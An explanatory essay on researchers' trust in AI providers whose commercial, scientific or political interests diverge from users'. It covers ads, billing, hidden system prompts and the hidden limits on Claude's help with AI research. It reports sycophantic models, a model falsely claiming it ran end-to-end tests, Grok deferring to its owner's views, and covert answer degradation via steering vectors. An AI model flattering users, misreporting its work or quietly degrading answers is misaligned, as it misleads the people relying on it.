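# Trust in AI research tools when the provider's interests differ from the user's

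## What does a researcher trust when using an AI model?

Many researchers now use AI models in their daily work, mostly large language models. A company trains such a model on very large amounts of text, and the model produces text, including computer code, in reply to written requests. A researcher may ask it to search the literature, write and run an analysis script, or judge whether a result is sound. The model usually runs on computers that the company controls, and the researcher uses it over the internet.

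A model's provider is the company that trains it, serves it to users, or both. The best known include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A provider has to earn money, control costs, keep up with competitors and stay on good terms with governments, and it may want to slow down research it considers dangerous. A researcher wants a correct and complete answer. These aims often go together, since a provider that gives bad answers loses customers. When they differ, the provider has a conflict of interest, because it can gain from giving advice that is not the best for the researcher.

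### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a researcher is training a small language model on her university's computers. For two days the loss, which measures the model's error, falls as it should. Then it rises sharply and stays high. She gives her code and logs to a commercial AI model and asks it to find out why the run failed and to summarise the literature on such failures.

A researcher who uses an AI model trusts, first, the provider's choices in training it. A system card is a provider's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Anthropic then trained the model further, aiming to make it behave according to values set out in a document the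 company calls a constitution. Such choices determine what the model learns about failed training runs. They also determine its habits, such as whether it reports that a log is ambiguous or tells the researcher what she wants to hear (sycophancy). A provider could train a model to favour the provider's own software or to be weak on some topic, and the researcher would see no sign of this because she has no unaltered version to compare it with.

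Outsiders know little about this layer. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) complain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that companies name broad categories of training data but conceal the specifics. Providers do not fully control this layer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) why real models fall short of it. Training can accidentally teach unwanted behaviour, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

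The serving layer consists of the instructions, filters, routing and settings that the provider runs between the request and the answer. It begins with the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and the user usually does not see. OpenAI wants its models to give its own instructions the most authority, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, and then the user's. If a hidden instruction from OpenAI or a developer conflicts with the researcher's request, the model should follow the hidden instruction. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT", but that wording does not cover a literature tool that another firm builds on an OpenAI model.

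According to *System prompts*, a page in its developer documentation, Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with web search turned on. In the Claude app, the researcher's request for a literature summary would probably use web search and so run under instructions she cannot read.

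The researcher also trusts the safeguard classifiers, separate programs that flag requests on restricted topics. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs, and for work that speeds up frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples of frontier development are pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. A university's small model is hardly the target, but the researcher's code may well contain a pretraining pipeline. Anthropic expects the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research, but acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and that precision still had to improve.

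If a researcher's request is flagged, what she sees depends on how she reached the model. In Claude's own apps, the request passes to a less capable model, called a fallback, and a notice tells her which model answered. Software that calls Claude through Anthropic's programming interface gets a refusal with a reason by default. Its developer can opt in to an automatic fallback instead, and the response data then record the switch, but the developer decides whether to tell the researcher. Anthropic has since launched newer versions, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 according to Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*, and the details may differ for those. A provider could also route requests to a cheaper model without any notice, and the researcher could not reliably tell from the wording of an answer which model wrote it.

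To review the literature, the system sends queries to a search service and selects some of the results to read. The provider can choose the service and influence how many results the model reads and from which sites. The researcher sees the papers that the answer cites but not the ones that the search missed or dropped, and a summary that omits the one paper contradicting the others reads as smoothly as a complete one. Sanders and Schneier (2023), in *Can We Build Trustworthy AI?*, cite web search as a precedent, arguing that Google's dependence on advertising led it to degrade its results. They want an AI assistant to show its user when it queries an outside service and when it rewrites the user's request.

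OpenAI points out that users interact with more than the model, and lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other parts. Two researchers who send the same prompt to a model of the same name may therefore be using different systems. The provider also decides how much information about these parts appears on the screen beside the answer.

### Reliance and trust

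Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one believes about its maker. If a model's output identifies the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a network) as the problem and the researcher lowers it, she has relied on the model. Trust is an attitude towards another party. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party.

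People often rely on things they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues describe how two parties can cooperate without trust if someone will punish deceit, if nothing important is at stake, or if the other side's motives plainly lead it to do what one wants anyway. People may also rely on something because they have no alternative. A researcher can try a lower learning rate suggested by an AI model without trusting the model or its provider, because a rerun will show whether it helped. If she pastes the model's literature summary into a grant application without opening the papers, she makes herself vulnerable to any errors in it.

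Even that is not necessarily trust. Mayer and colleagues adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. People trust when they recognize that they may be disappointed and go ahead anyway. Someone who never considers an alternative is merely confident, like a person who leaves home each morning without thinking to bring a weapon. By this definition, a researcher who has never thought about system prompts or fallbacks has not decided to trust her provider.

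Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any. Similarly, if a model always recommended its provider's own cloud service, experienced users would learn to predict this and discount the advice, but they would have no reason to trust the provider about cloud services. Related research on trust in automation examines how closely people's reliance on a machine matches its actual dependability.

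### Can anyone trust a tool?

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. One could therefore object that a model is a tool, like a thermometer, which people judge by its accuracy rather than trust or distrust. On this view, a researcher should ask how often the model is wrong on problems like hers instead of whether to trust it.

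The usual answer is that a researcher who uses an AI model trusts its provider. Unlike a thermometer's manufacturer, who cannot alter the instrument after selling it, the provider of a hosted model controls every layer during every request and can change any of them overnight. The model's past reliability is a guide to its future reliability only if the provider leaves the system unchanged or improves it, and that depends on how people behave. Sanders and Schneier likewise locate the problem in the provider. They argue that the technology is advancing quickly enough, but that large companies own it and run it for their own profit, which they call a conflict of interest that destroys trust.

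The reply succeeds for hosted models. It has less force for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A researcher who runs one on her own machine avoids the provider's serving layer and has only the training to worry about. The reply also doesn't justify reading a motive into every odd answer, because providers neither intend nor foresee much of their models' behaviour. Mayer and colleagues built their model of trust for two individuals inside an organisation, so it fits a customer and a company somewhat less well.

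### Three grounds for trusting a provider

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on what makes people seem trustworthy and reduced a long list of traits to ability, benevolence and integrity. Each can be high while the others are low.

Ability is skill within a particular domain. Researchers have more evidence about ability than about the other grounds for trust, because providers and outside groups publish benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test problems. These scores measure only ability, and less broadly than it may seem, since skill at competition mathematics does not guarantee skill at reading training logs. Each score also applies to only one configuration of the system. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as the unrestricted Mythos 5 when the safety classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 when they do. The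 headline score would therefore mislead a researcher whose request is flagged. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations in-house, so even the evidence of ability comes largely from the company the researcher is deciding whether to trust.

Benevolence is the wish to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé with no obligation and no reward. A company with a vast number of customers seems unlikely to have that kind of attachment to one of them. People who expect honest service from a provider usually reason instead that it needs satisfied customers. On Mayer and colleagues' account, relying on this is cooperation without trust, because it depends on the provider's motives happening to favor the researcher. It is a good reason to expect honest service when their interests match, but not when they differ.

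Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently puts profit above everything else lacks integrity in this sense unless its customers accept that principle. Evidence of integrity includes past conduct, credible reports from others, and a match between words and actions. OpenAI, for example, says it intends to optimise its models' responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue, and it has released tests that compare its models' behaviour with its Model Spec. Unlike an exam score, these tests bear on integrity, but OpenAI wrote them, and the Model Spec covers the model rather than the whole product. Carson and colleagues see a mismatch in how AI companies market their models as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for the models' failures.

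Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before either side has had much chance to show goodwill. A researcher's relationship with a large provider may never get past that stage, so integrity is the reason for trust that most needs evidence.

### Why not check everything?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig explains why research cannot work if researchers trust no one and verify every claim themselves. He observes that people hold countless beliefs without having the evidence for them, and argues that such a belief can still be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B may rationally believe it too, even if B could not follow A's reasons. B needs grounds for thinking that A has carried out the necessary inquiry.

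Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then analysed the pictures, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on its share. The groups measured 300,000 events and found 47 of the kind they were looking for. No single person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own paper came about. Hardwig adds that most footnotes in scholarly work are appeals to authority, and that experts are often laymen even within their own fields.

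He also says a layman may refuse to defer to an expert who, for example, has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He argues that this matters much less between peers, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. A conflict of interest therefore does most harm when the person receiving the advice is least able to check it. A researcher is close to being a peer when she judges a proposed bug fix in her own code, but she is a layman when the model summarises forty papers from a neighbouring field.

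Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects this account's claim that B's reasons are no evidence for the thing believed. The dispute matters little here, because on either view B's belief is only as good as the inquiry behind it.

An AI model fits Hardwig's picture least well on that condition. His experts have done sustained work before they speak, whereas a model can write up an inquiry it never carried out. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers includes a case in which the model's output included a false claim that end-to-end testing had been done.

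### Four explanations for the same bad answer

Suppose a damaged data file caused the researcher's failure, but the AI model's answer gives the learning rate as the cause and cites five papers in support. The model could have come to give this answer in at least four different ways.

A wrong answer may be an honest error, which the provider did not intend and has nothing to gain from. Even specialists can find such errors hard to spot. Anthropic reports that experts who tested Mythos 5 for dangerous chemical knowledge noted that it presented derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them, and that only an independent derivation could show which. Such errors are a reason to doubt the system's ability, but not the provider's motives.

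The diagnosis may be the result of an announced restriction, where a classifier flagged the request and an older model wrote the answer. The provider knowingly gave the researcher less than its best, for its own reasons, and told her. She may resent the policy, but she can trust the answer less or take the question elsewhere, and the provider's integrity is intact. If she used another company's tool and it didn't pass on the notice, she is in the same position as with an honest error.

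A provider may silently degrade a model's answers, deliberately giving a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic at first announced a safeguard of this kind for frontier AI development, in system-card text quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Willison reported a day later that Anthropic had replaced it with a visible fallback after protests. A researcher who knows that a provider silently degrades answers has to question even the ones that look good. She may also spend weeks on a false lead that she would have dropped at once if she had seen a notice.

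An AI model may also steer a researcher toward a choice that benefits someone else. Sanders and Schneier imagine a chatbot that recommends a resort, and ask whether it did so because of the traveller's tastes or because the hotel chain pays the company a kickback. Similarly, a researcher might ask a model to diagnose a training problem and be told to move her training to a paid service that the provider sells. Even if the resort is pleasant or the paid service works, the user may have been steered away from what she would have chosen on neutral advice.

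A researcher can rarely tell from one answer whether the model made an honest error, steered her, or silently degraded its work, but she can learn more from a large number of answers. Honest errors should be unrelated to who profits from them, while steering pushes recommendations in one direction. Silent degradation should show up as poor work on the topics that a provider wants to protect. Poor work on those topics is weak evidence by itself, because a model will also do badly on subjects that its training data covered thinly. Companies keep much of what they know about training large models to themselves, so the subject where a provider has the most reason to hold back help may also be one where its model had little to learn from.

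## Where do a provider's interests part from a researcher's?

A researcher needs to know what a provider stands to gain in order to recognise answers that favour it. Some of the provider's interests are commercial, and others are scientific or political. Its safety rules may also prevent the tool from giving her a good answer, even when the company earns nothing from the restriction.

### Advertising and sponsorship

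In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described their new search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix they warned against funding search with advertising, which Google began selling two years later. Their search for "cellular phone" returned, near the top, a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that an engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected ad-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One company had already caused an uproar by openly selling the top position. But they warned that an engine could also quietly raise the scores of friendly firms a little and lower their competitors', which users would find very hard to detect.

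OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adult users in the United States in February 2026. The ads appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A student with a free account may therefore see ads that a professor with a university licence does not. In August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By October, the programme had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

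In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it will label ads and place them separately, and that it will not sell conversations to advertisers. It chooses ads by matching what advertisers submit to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, so conversations affect which ads appear even if OpenAI keeps its promises. OpenAI also keeps ads away from health and politics, so a medical researcher may see few of them. In September it began testing chatbots that represent advertisers and talk to users who click on their ads. According to OpenAI in CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*, these chatbots are also labelled and separate from the original chat.

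Other providers have made different choices about advertising. In November 2026 the news agency AFP reported, in The Standard's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising*, that Microsoft had shown ads in the public version of its Copilot assistant since 2023 and that Perplexity had experimented with them since 2024. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*, a Microsoft employee said the Copilot ads started in 2024. Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the summaries on its search pages, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. It has twice denied having plans for ads in its Gemini assistant, but AFP reported that it was considering them. Anthropic has no plans for ads in Claude.

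A researcher is most exposed to a provider's competing interests when she asks what to buy or use, such as a statistics package, a cloud service or a supplier of antibodies. OpenAI tells advertisers that people use ChatGPT to choose business software, among other things. She can see a labelled ad, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether someone has altered the answers to favour a product. Experiments with sponsored answers test how models respond to instructions the experimenters wrote, so they don't show what instructions a provider has given.

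Providers can also change the wording of such promises. In November 2026 OpenAI edited its documentation for shopping results in ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* in the trade publication AdExchanger. The old text described the results as selected independently and not influenced by any OpenAI partnership. OpenAI kept the statement that the results are not ads but removed the part about partnerships. One reading, which AdExchanger calls cynical, is that OpenAI is making room for paid influence. The edit doesn't prove this, and it concerns shopping, not literature searches. But a researcher who relied on the old wording would have had to reread the documentation to learn of the change.

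OpenAI has a strong reason to keep its promise, because an assistant loses most of its value if people don't believe its answers. Its subscribers can also leave. But only about five percent of users paid, according to an estimate from early 2025 in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. The pressure to sell ads can also grow, as it has at Google. Google's share price fell more than 10% after it reported a slowdown in search advertising. AdExchanger's *Google’s AI Ad Losses Are Meta’s Gain* blames the slowdown on AI Mode. Google has since been adding ads to AI Mode that appear as users ask follow-up questions.

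### User approval

Providers want users to like the answers they get, because satisfied users come back. They also use people's approval in training. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The provider trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the main model learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) analysed a set of such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

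The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after users reported that the model flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, trial users liked the model, and OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It followed the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

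Sycophancy is particularly harmful to a researcher testing a hypothesis, because she asks for an opinion to find out whether she is wrong. Suppose she thinks her hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and asks a model to assess her evidence. A good critic might endorse a true hypothesis 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, so an endorsement should raise her confidence to 75%. A sycophantic model might endorse true hypotheses 90% of the time and false ones 80% of the time, so its endorsement should raise her confidence only to about 53%. If she mistakes the sycophantic model for a good critic, she will be far too confident in her hypothesis and may spend months on it. The model can do similar damage without stating anything false, for example by suggesting only analyses that are likely to confirm her hypothesis.

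Users can notice crude flattery, as ChatGPT's users did within days, but mild agreement with a plausible hypothesis is much harder to spot because it sounds like what a competent colleague would say about a good idea. A researcher can test for this by starting a new conversation, presenting the same hypothesis as a rival's work or arguing for the opposite, and seeing whether the tool's assessment changes.

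A provider can train a sycophantic model without intending to. In a consumer product, user ratings are a cheap and reasonable guide to quality for many requests, and a company that trains on them may be trying to serve its users. Businesses that pay for analysis or working code have more use for a model that finds their mistakes, which gives providers a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. That reason is weaker when users never learn that the model's praise was wrong.

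### Costs and billing

A provider pays for the computing time behind every answer, and how it charges determines whether it gains by doing less work or more. If a researcher pays a fixed subscription, each extra minute of computing on her question reduces the provider's profit. The provider takes in more money when the model writes more if she pays by the token (a word or piece of a word) instead.

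Providers that sell subscriptions are tempted to send requests to a smaller model, cut short the model's reasoning or have it read fewer sources. They do some of this openly. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, a program that sends each ChatGPT request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The router failed for part of a day soon after launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Routing can serve both provider and user, since few people want to wait a minute for the name of a Python function. But a hard question that looks easy may go to the fast model. A researcher who asks why her loss curve jumped may then get a quick list of the usual causes, when a longer look at the logs would have found a damaged file.

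A researcher would struggle to tell whether a tool's answers got worse because the provider was saving money or by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs in its serving systems that had worsened some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. Some users had suspected the company of lowering quality to cut costs. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. The bugs explain the complaints without any bad motive, but users had to rely on Anthropic's own account of them.

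Customers who pay by the token may pay for text they never see. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the programming interface does not show these tokens, but customers pay for them at the same rate as the answer. At $10 per million tokens, a response with 18,000 hidden tokens and 2,000 visible ones would cost a researcher 20 cents, 18 of them for text she could not inspect. A provider could charge more by making its model reason longer than necessary or by overstating the token count. Outsiders have devised tests for overbilling and for the substitution of cheaper models, but a customer can tell little from a single bill.

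Price competition limits both temptations. Large customers run the same tasks on several companies' models and compare quality and total cost, so a provider whose model pads its reasoning will look expensive. Individual researchers benefit from these comparisons only if the provider gives them the same system it gives large customers.

### Competition

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the model's reasoning steps. A company can train a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one by using the expensive model's outputs, and full reasoning steps make particularly good training material.

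Providers also use their contracts to limit competition. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI forbade customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, Anthropic forbade them from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and Google had a similar rule for developers using the Gemini API. These rules delay rivals, who have to do the expensive development work themselves.

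These clauses don't affect most researchers, such as a historian who asks for help with Latin, because they aren't building a rival product. They can cause difficulty in machine learning and neighbouring fields, where a university group might use a commercial model to label data and then train a small model on the labels. If the group releases the small model and people use it in place of the commercial one, it arguably competes. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They found that the terms varied greatly in how strict and specific they were, and that vague wording left researchers to guess whether their interpretation matched the company's. Companies also change their terms at irregular intervals, so a project that complies at the start may fall out of compliance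 before it ends.

Providers do enforce these rules. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. It said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as is usual in the industry. That exception matters to academics, who often study models by comparing them.

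A customer will almost certainly notice losing an account, and will normally notice a refusal, but she would not notice if a model helped with a rival project slightly less well than it could. People feared this would happen when Anthropic announced hidden limits on help with frontier AI development. Commercial pressure limits how far a provider can go, because AI researchers use these models heavily, influence what their institutions buy, and have alternatives, including open-weight models whose licences permit training on the output.

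### The provider as a rival scientist

Providers increasingly do science as well as sell tools for it. Anthropic has a biology lab and sells Claude Science, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind also have research tools. A researcher who discusses an unpublished idea with one of these tools is in effect giving it to an organisation that may want to publish in the same field.

The researcher's plan determines what the provider may do with her idea. ChatGPT's individual plans have allowed OpenAI to train on conversations unless the user opts out, while OpenAI's business plans and API have excluded customers' data from training by default. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on individual users' chats if they allowed it, but that commercial customers would be excluded. A provider may therefore be able to train on a paragraph from a grant proposal if a researcher pastes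 it into her personal account, but not if she uses her university's.

Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* describes a study in which a team from the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft watched 15 researchers search the literature and develop ideas with AI tools while thinking aloud. Only two raised concerns about confidentiality, one of them that a company would train on her prompts and leak her research question. Participants routinely typed in draft research questions and unpublished work. Ten of the 15, however, limited AI to low-stakes tasks and kept their core analysis out of the tools. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but it is plausible that researchers would share unpublished work despite worrying about confidentiality, since pasting in a draft helps immediately and any leak would come later and be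 hard to trace.

*Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) describes how an idea might leak from one user to others. Cao calls the working logic of an idea, apart from its wording, an "idea unit". Copyright does not protect this logic. By accepting the terms of service, a user may license the provider to use her content to improve its services. The provider logs the conversation. Software then selects some conversations for human review, and Cao suspects that novel, complex prompts are attractive candidates because they are useful for training. The provider adds the selected material to a training set, and the next model may absorb the idea and offer it to other people. By then, no record connects the model's new ability to the user who supplied the idea. Cao wants users to be able to control what happens to their ideas, trace them and share in any gains.

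Each of these steps is possible, but Cao infers the sequence from companies' published documents and does not measure how often an idea goes through all of them. There is reason to think this is rare. Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models reproduce text much more readily when it occurs many times in the training data, and a new idea may occur in only one person's chats. This evidence is indirect, however, because learning an idea is not the same as reproducing a passage.

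A provider can also profit openly from customers' discoveries, by contract. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing would let providers share in the value created as AI moved into areas such as drug discovery. A company that took a share would want its customers' research to succeed, which would bring its interests closer to theirs. But it would also have a reason to prefer patentable results to open ones.

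The fear of losing an idea led to a public dispute in September 2026. Anthropic announced that AI agents had discovered a biological system with little human direction. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude searched huge gene databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. One found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in jumbo phages, which are large viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs.

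Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had told Claude about them. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that he had used Claude regularly for about three years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper on the enzymes with it. The New York Times reviewed messages and files that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. Mestre doubted that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly. He was also struck that they had used data from a 2022 experiment, which his group had analysed for the same purpose a year earlier.

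Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. Yoon and colleagues add that records of the agents' sessions show Claude recognising the pattern by reading the DNA itself. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the underlying enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre responds that his group had found that pattern more than a year earlier.

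He does not claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. In a CNN interview carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he gave two possible explanations. His information may have reached the model through training, or, as he thought more plausible, the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The second explanation fits the other evidence better. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. A 2023 patent filing covered the enzymes that Mestre had found, and another specialist said that many people in the field knew of the systems. The 2022 data were an obvious place to look for anyone asking whether the viruses use these genes, and research groups often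 reach the same result independently.

But no one outside Anthropic, including Mestre, can rule out the first explanation, because the company has the training records and its report did not give the exact prompts. Its denial also goes further than its terms, which permit training on some users' chats. Mestre has since begun to move his work to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results. Anthropic therefore loses business even if it did nothing wrong. The risk of such losses is the main commercial reason for a provider to leave its customers' ideas alone, and it would be a stronger reason if customers could find out when a provider had used them.

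### Owners' and governments' politics

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the record of its work showed that it had searched for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. He guessed that the model, when asked for its own opinion, had reasoned that it should check Musk's because he owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction that answers should not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

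If that is right, nobody at xAI had to instruct the model to follow its owner. The case came to light because Grok displayed its searches. A political scientist who used a model without such a display to summarise a debate, or to code the slant of newspaper articles, would see only the result. She might never suspect the owner's influence, because each judgement would look defensible by itself.

Governments can demand more of a provider than its owner might choose. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens the state. Models from Chinese companies often refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and tend to repeat the official position on Taiwan. A historian will notice a refusal, but political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025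 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on tests of code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. With neutral prompts, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of the model, so the cause lay in its training and not in DeepSeek's online service. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code on purpose, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training it to follow the party line.

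The United States government also sets conditions on the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so a provider that wants those contracts has a reason to satisfy officials' idea of neutrality.

Providers that sell worldwide can't please one government or owner without putting off customers elsewhere, and competitors are quick to publicise embarrassing answers. Open weights also let others retrain a model, as Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to answer questions the original avoided. Politics will hardly matter for most work in chemistry or mathematics. It matters most in history, law and the social sciences, where a slanted summary is hardest to distinguish from a reasonable interpretation.

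### Safety rules that protect other people

A provider may also refuse to help a researcher because her request could endanger others. This is a different kind of divergence, because the provider may gain nothing by refusing. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a dangerous compound to an unlicensed chemist may be in the same position, but the chemist still can't buy the compound.

Davidson and colleagues name security research, computational social science and psychological studies as fields where the terms cause difficulties. OpenAI forbids using its services to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from personal traits or profiling, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict systems that infer people's emotions. There are good reasons for these rules, but a criminologist might need to make crime predictions to show that they are unfair, and the software can't easily distinguish her from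 a police force that wants to use them. A biologist who studies how a virus infects cells has the same problem with safeguard classifiers, because her questions resemble those of someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

The provider may refuse, answer in general terms or use a fallback. The researcher will notice a refusal but may not notice a vaguer or weaker answer. The provider has a better excuse for secrecy here than with advertising, because malicious users could use a notice to work out which wording to change. But the secrecy harms honest researchers just as much as it does with advertising.

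A provider's safety motives are also hard to separate from its commercial ones. Caution protects a company from lawsuits and regulation, and the company may relax it when there is money to be made. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms described its services as not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Anthropic, whose terms class healthcare as a high-risk use, announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. A restriction can also give the provider's own scientists an advantage. Yoon and colleagues trace the discovery of the ARTs to signals inside Mythos 5, which lacks the biology classifiers that Fable 5 customers face. Anthropic may have restricted Fable 5 only for safety, but an outside biologist in the same field is still at a disadvantage.

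Excessive caution hurts the provider too, because researchers who meet too many refusals will use another model. A provider can reduce the conflict by checking who researchers are and giving them fuller access, though it then decides which scientists qualify.

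## What happened when Anthropic limited Claude's help with AI research?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card of more than 300 pages. The model had new safeguards for several subjects, and for most of them Anthropic told users when a safeguard was applied to their request. It made an exception for frontier model development, which means building the most capable AI models. In the first version of the card, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

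When the visible safeguards flagged a request, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers only these handovers, and the hidden limit worked without one, so AI researchers could not use it to estimate how often that limit might affect them.

### How the hidden limit could weaken an answer

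Anthropic named three methods, which *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists as prompt modification, steering vectors and fine-tuning.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A provider might add an instruction to answer only in general terms, and the user would not see it.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations while the model produces an answer. Researchers can find one by recording the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of texts, such as careful and careless code, and taking the difference. Adding that difference makes the output more like one of the two sets. It doesn't change the user's request or the model's parameters.

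Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which changes the model's parameters. A provider could fine-tune a version of its model to do worse at one kind of task and use that version only for requests that a classifier flags.

Whichever method Anthropic used, the answer would look the same as usual and carry the same model name. If a classifier wrongly flagged the university researcher's training script as frontier development, and this added an instruction to stay general, Claude might give her sound advice about learning rates without mentioning the damaged data file.

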